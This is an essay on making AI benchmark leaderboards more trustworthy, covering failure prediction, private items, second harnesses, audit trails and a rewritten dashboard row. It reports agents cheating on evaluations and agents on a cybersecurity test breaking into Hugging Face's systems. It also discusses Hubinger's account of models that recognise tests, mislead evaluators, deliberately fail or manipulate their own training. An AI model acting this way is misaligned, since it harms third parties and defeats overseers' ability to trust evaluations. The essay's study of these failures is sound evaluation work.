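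*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which each entry pairs a language model with a program that predicts the model's successes without seeing its answers. The main score is the share of tasks a user could hand to the model while keeping errors within a set limit. Scoring the predictions alone would reward a model that always fails, because its failures are perfectly predictable.

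For each of 41 models, 12 simple programs trained on MMLU-Pro questions predicted the model's results on other MMLU-Pro questions. Most did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. When the tolerated error fell from 20% to 10%, the share of usable tasks dropped sharply. The results were worse still on BBH, which the programs hadn't seen in training.

These figures look much worse than ADeLe's, but the choice of items probably explains a lot of the difference. A program that used the same general approach as Pacchiardi and colleagues, with only a numerical summary of each question's words, had an average AUROC of 0.81 on ADeLe's familiar tasks. ADeLe's items come from 63 tasks that range from very easy to very hard, so likely failures are easier to spot than they are when comparing two exam questions. An insurer whose claims are all fairly similar should expect results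 closer to PredictaBoard's.

The models in PredictaBoard date from 2024 or earlier, and its prediction programs were only a starting point. But people don't do much better. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a finding that people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance. A dashboard that published the usable share at several error limits would at least show readers how little they can predict.

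### Private items, second harnesses and records

Keeping test items private makes it harder for models to memorise them, and replacing the items regularly limits the damage from leaks. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two programming benchmarks, in which Riddell and others found that models did better on the items that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Familiar-looking problems may also be easier, so leaks may not explain the whole gap. LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, records when each problem appeared, so evaluators can test a model only on problems newer than its training data.

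Outsiders can't check a private answer key for mistakes, and even FrontierMath, which experts wrote, had many. A publisher can reduce this problem by giving independent reviewers access and releasing old items once it has replaced them. It also has to keep some items from each round so that scores from different rounds can be put on the same scale.

Running each model with a second harness or scaffold shows whether one model's lead over another depends on the software. In the earlier illustration, a second scaffold raised the highest possible reliability of a ranking from 0.67 to 0.80, and a third would raise it only to 0.86. The second scaffold doubles the cost of testing, but a publisher can save money by using it only for models with similar scores.

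Evaluators can also read the records of what an agent did. METR found both cheating and wrongly rejected answers this way. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, and nobody could have learned this from the agents' score.

Reading a few records gives limited assurance. If an evaluator reads 30 randomly chosen successes and finds no cheating, the true rate of cheating could still be as high as 9.5%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of finding none (0.905³⁰). Lowering that limit to 1% requires reading about 300 records, and each may contain hundreds of steps. A second model can do some of the reading, but it will miss some cheating too.

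### Item-level results and audit trails

Publishing a right-or-wrong result for every item costs almost nothing and can make a comparison much more certain. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 77% on the same 1,000 items. With only the two totals, a reader would calculate a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference, so the lead could be due to chance. The item-level results might show that A alone solved 60 items, B alone solved 30, and the two models had the same result on the rest. Only those 90 items affect the difference, and its standard error is then:

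√(90 − 30² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.9 points

The lead is now more than three standard errors. If the same data instead showed that the models disagree on 400 items, the lead would still be unconvincing. The studies by Sha and Zhao and by Pacchiardi and colleagues both depended on published item-level results. A publisher can release such results without revealing private questions by identifying each item with a code number.

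Ganhotra wants publishers to go further and adopt the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Beside each score, the publisher would report:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which details the tests require but the tasks don't mention
- what the publisher did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

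The second score can differ considerably from the first. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including 20 of the 82 that OpenAI's auditors judged faulty. Its headline score is 80%, but it passes 380 of the other 418 tasks, or 91%. The 91% can't be taken as the true score either, because the 418 could still include tests that accept bad solutions and tasks whose answers have leaked.

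Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a private programming benchmark but disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a gain on such a test reflects a real improvement in the model.

Good audits take a lot of work. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers review each of the 286 tasks that a filter had flagged, a total of 1,430 reviews. An audit trail also helps only the people who read it. Most of the eight researchers in *The Trust Paradox* knew little about leaderboards, so they would be unlikely to open a long appendix. Publishers should therefore put the two scores side by side in the table.

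### Whether prediction is enough

Some critics object that better suites would still produce only scores. In their view, a score leaves out the conditions and causes of a model's behaviour, so nobody can know when the behaviour will change. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger makes a more specific argument in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). He distinguishes a model's capability, meaning whether it could do something if it tried, from its alignment, which includes whether it would try. How far he trusts a test depends on what the evaluator does first:

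| What the evaluator does | When it fails | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model as it is | The model recognises the test and chooses its answers to mislead | Not trustworthy for more advanced systems |
| Trains the model by rewarding success, then tests it | The model never shows the successful behaviour, so there is nothing to reward | Sometimes reliable, for capability |
| Trains the model on a random part of the items, then tests it on the rest | The model manipulates its own training | Probably reliable for capability until models are well beyond human ability |
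| Studies how the model works inside | Nobody yet knows how to measure how well people understand a model | Needed for alignment |

Training a model on the right answers before testing it helps because this will correct a model that deliberately gives wrong ones. But it can't show whether the model would have done the task without that training, so it is of little use for testing alignment. Hubinger is therefore more optimistic about testing capability than alignment, but only if the model is trained first. Most suites test models without this training, which puts them in the least trustworthy group. Outside evaluators often can't do the training because it requires access that developers may not give.

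Like a poor setup, deliberate failure mainly makes low scores untrustworthy. This matters little to an insurer choosing between models that score high on claim forms, but much more to a regulator who takes a low score as proof that a model can't help someone build a weapon.

The reply to the critics is that most decisions need only good predictions. The insurer wants to know which claims the model will get wrong and can do without knowing what happens inside it. It can check a sample of claims every month, so it will soon notice if the predictions stop being accurate.

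That reply is convincing when the new tasks resemble the old ones and mistakes are common enough to count. But ADeLe's predictions became less accurate on new benchmarks, and very rare failures are almost impossible to measure. To show by testing alone that a model does something disastrous in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses, an evaluator would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaved the same way in both. Understanding how the model works would be very valuable for supporting that kind of claim, but no dashboard can yet report it.

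ADeLe falls between the two positions. It can explain a failure by identifying a task demand that exceeded the model's ability. But Zhou and colleagues infer each ability from the model's right and wrong answers, so the explanation doesn't show what went wrong inside the model.

### A dashboard row, rewritten

Suppose a dashboard contains this row:

| Model | Document processing |
|---|---|
| Model A | 84 |

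A publisher that had taken the steps above could replace it with this one, in which all the details are invented:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model A finds the requested name, date or amount in a typed English document 84% of the time |
| Conditions | 500 private items, written after the model's training ended; one attempt each; no tools; standard reasoning setting |
| Uncertainty from the choice of items | 81% to 87% for new items of the same kind (95% interval) |
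| Second harness | 79% on the same items |
| Answer key | Reviewers found 4 wrong answers in a random 100 items |
| Records | No cheating in 60 randomly chosen successes, so the rate is probably below 5% |
| Comparison | Model B scored 79% with the first harness and 80% with the second |
| Not tested | Handwriting, photographs, conflicting documents, decisions about payment, and whether staff would notice a mistake |

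A reader who saw only the original row might have concluded that model A could probably handle insurance claims and was clearly better than a model that scored 79. The new row shows that A's lead depends on the harness, and that the test didn't include deciding whether to pay a claim. The new row takes up far more space, so a publisher with 40 benchmarks would have to show a short version and let readers open the rest.

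The longer row could also make readers overconfident. The horse-racing handicappers grew more confident with every extra set of figures, and readers might too when they see so many signs of careful work. A publisher could test this by showing each version to half of its readers, asking them to predict how the model will do on new tasks, and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy.
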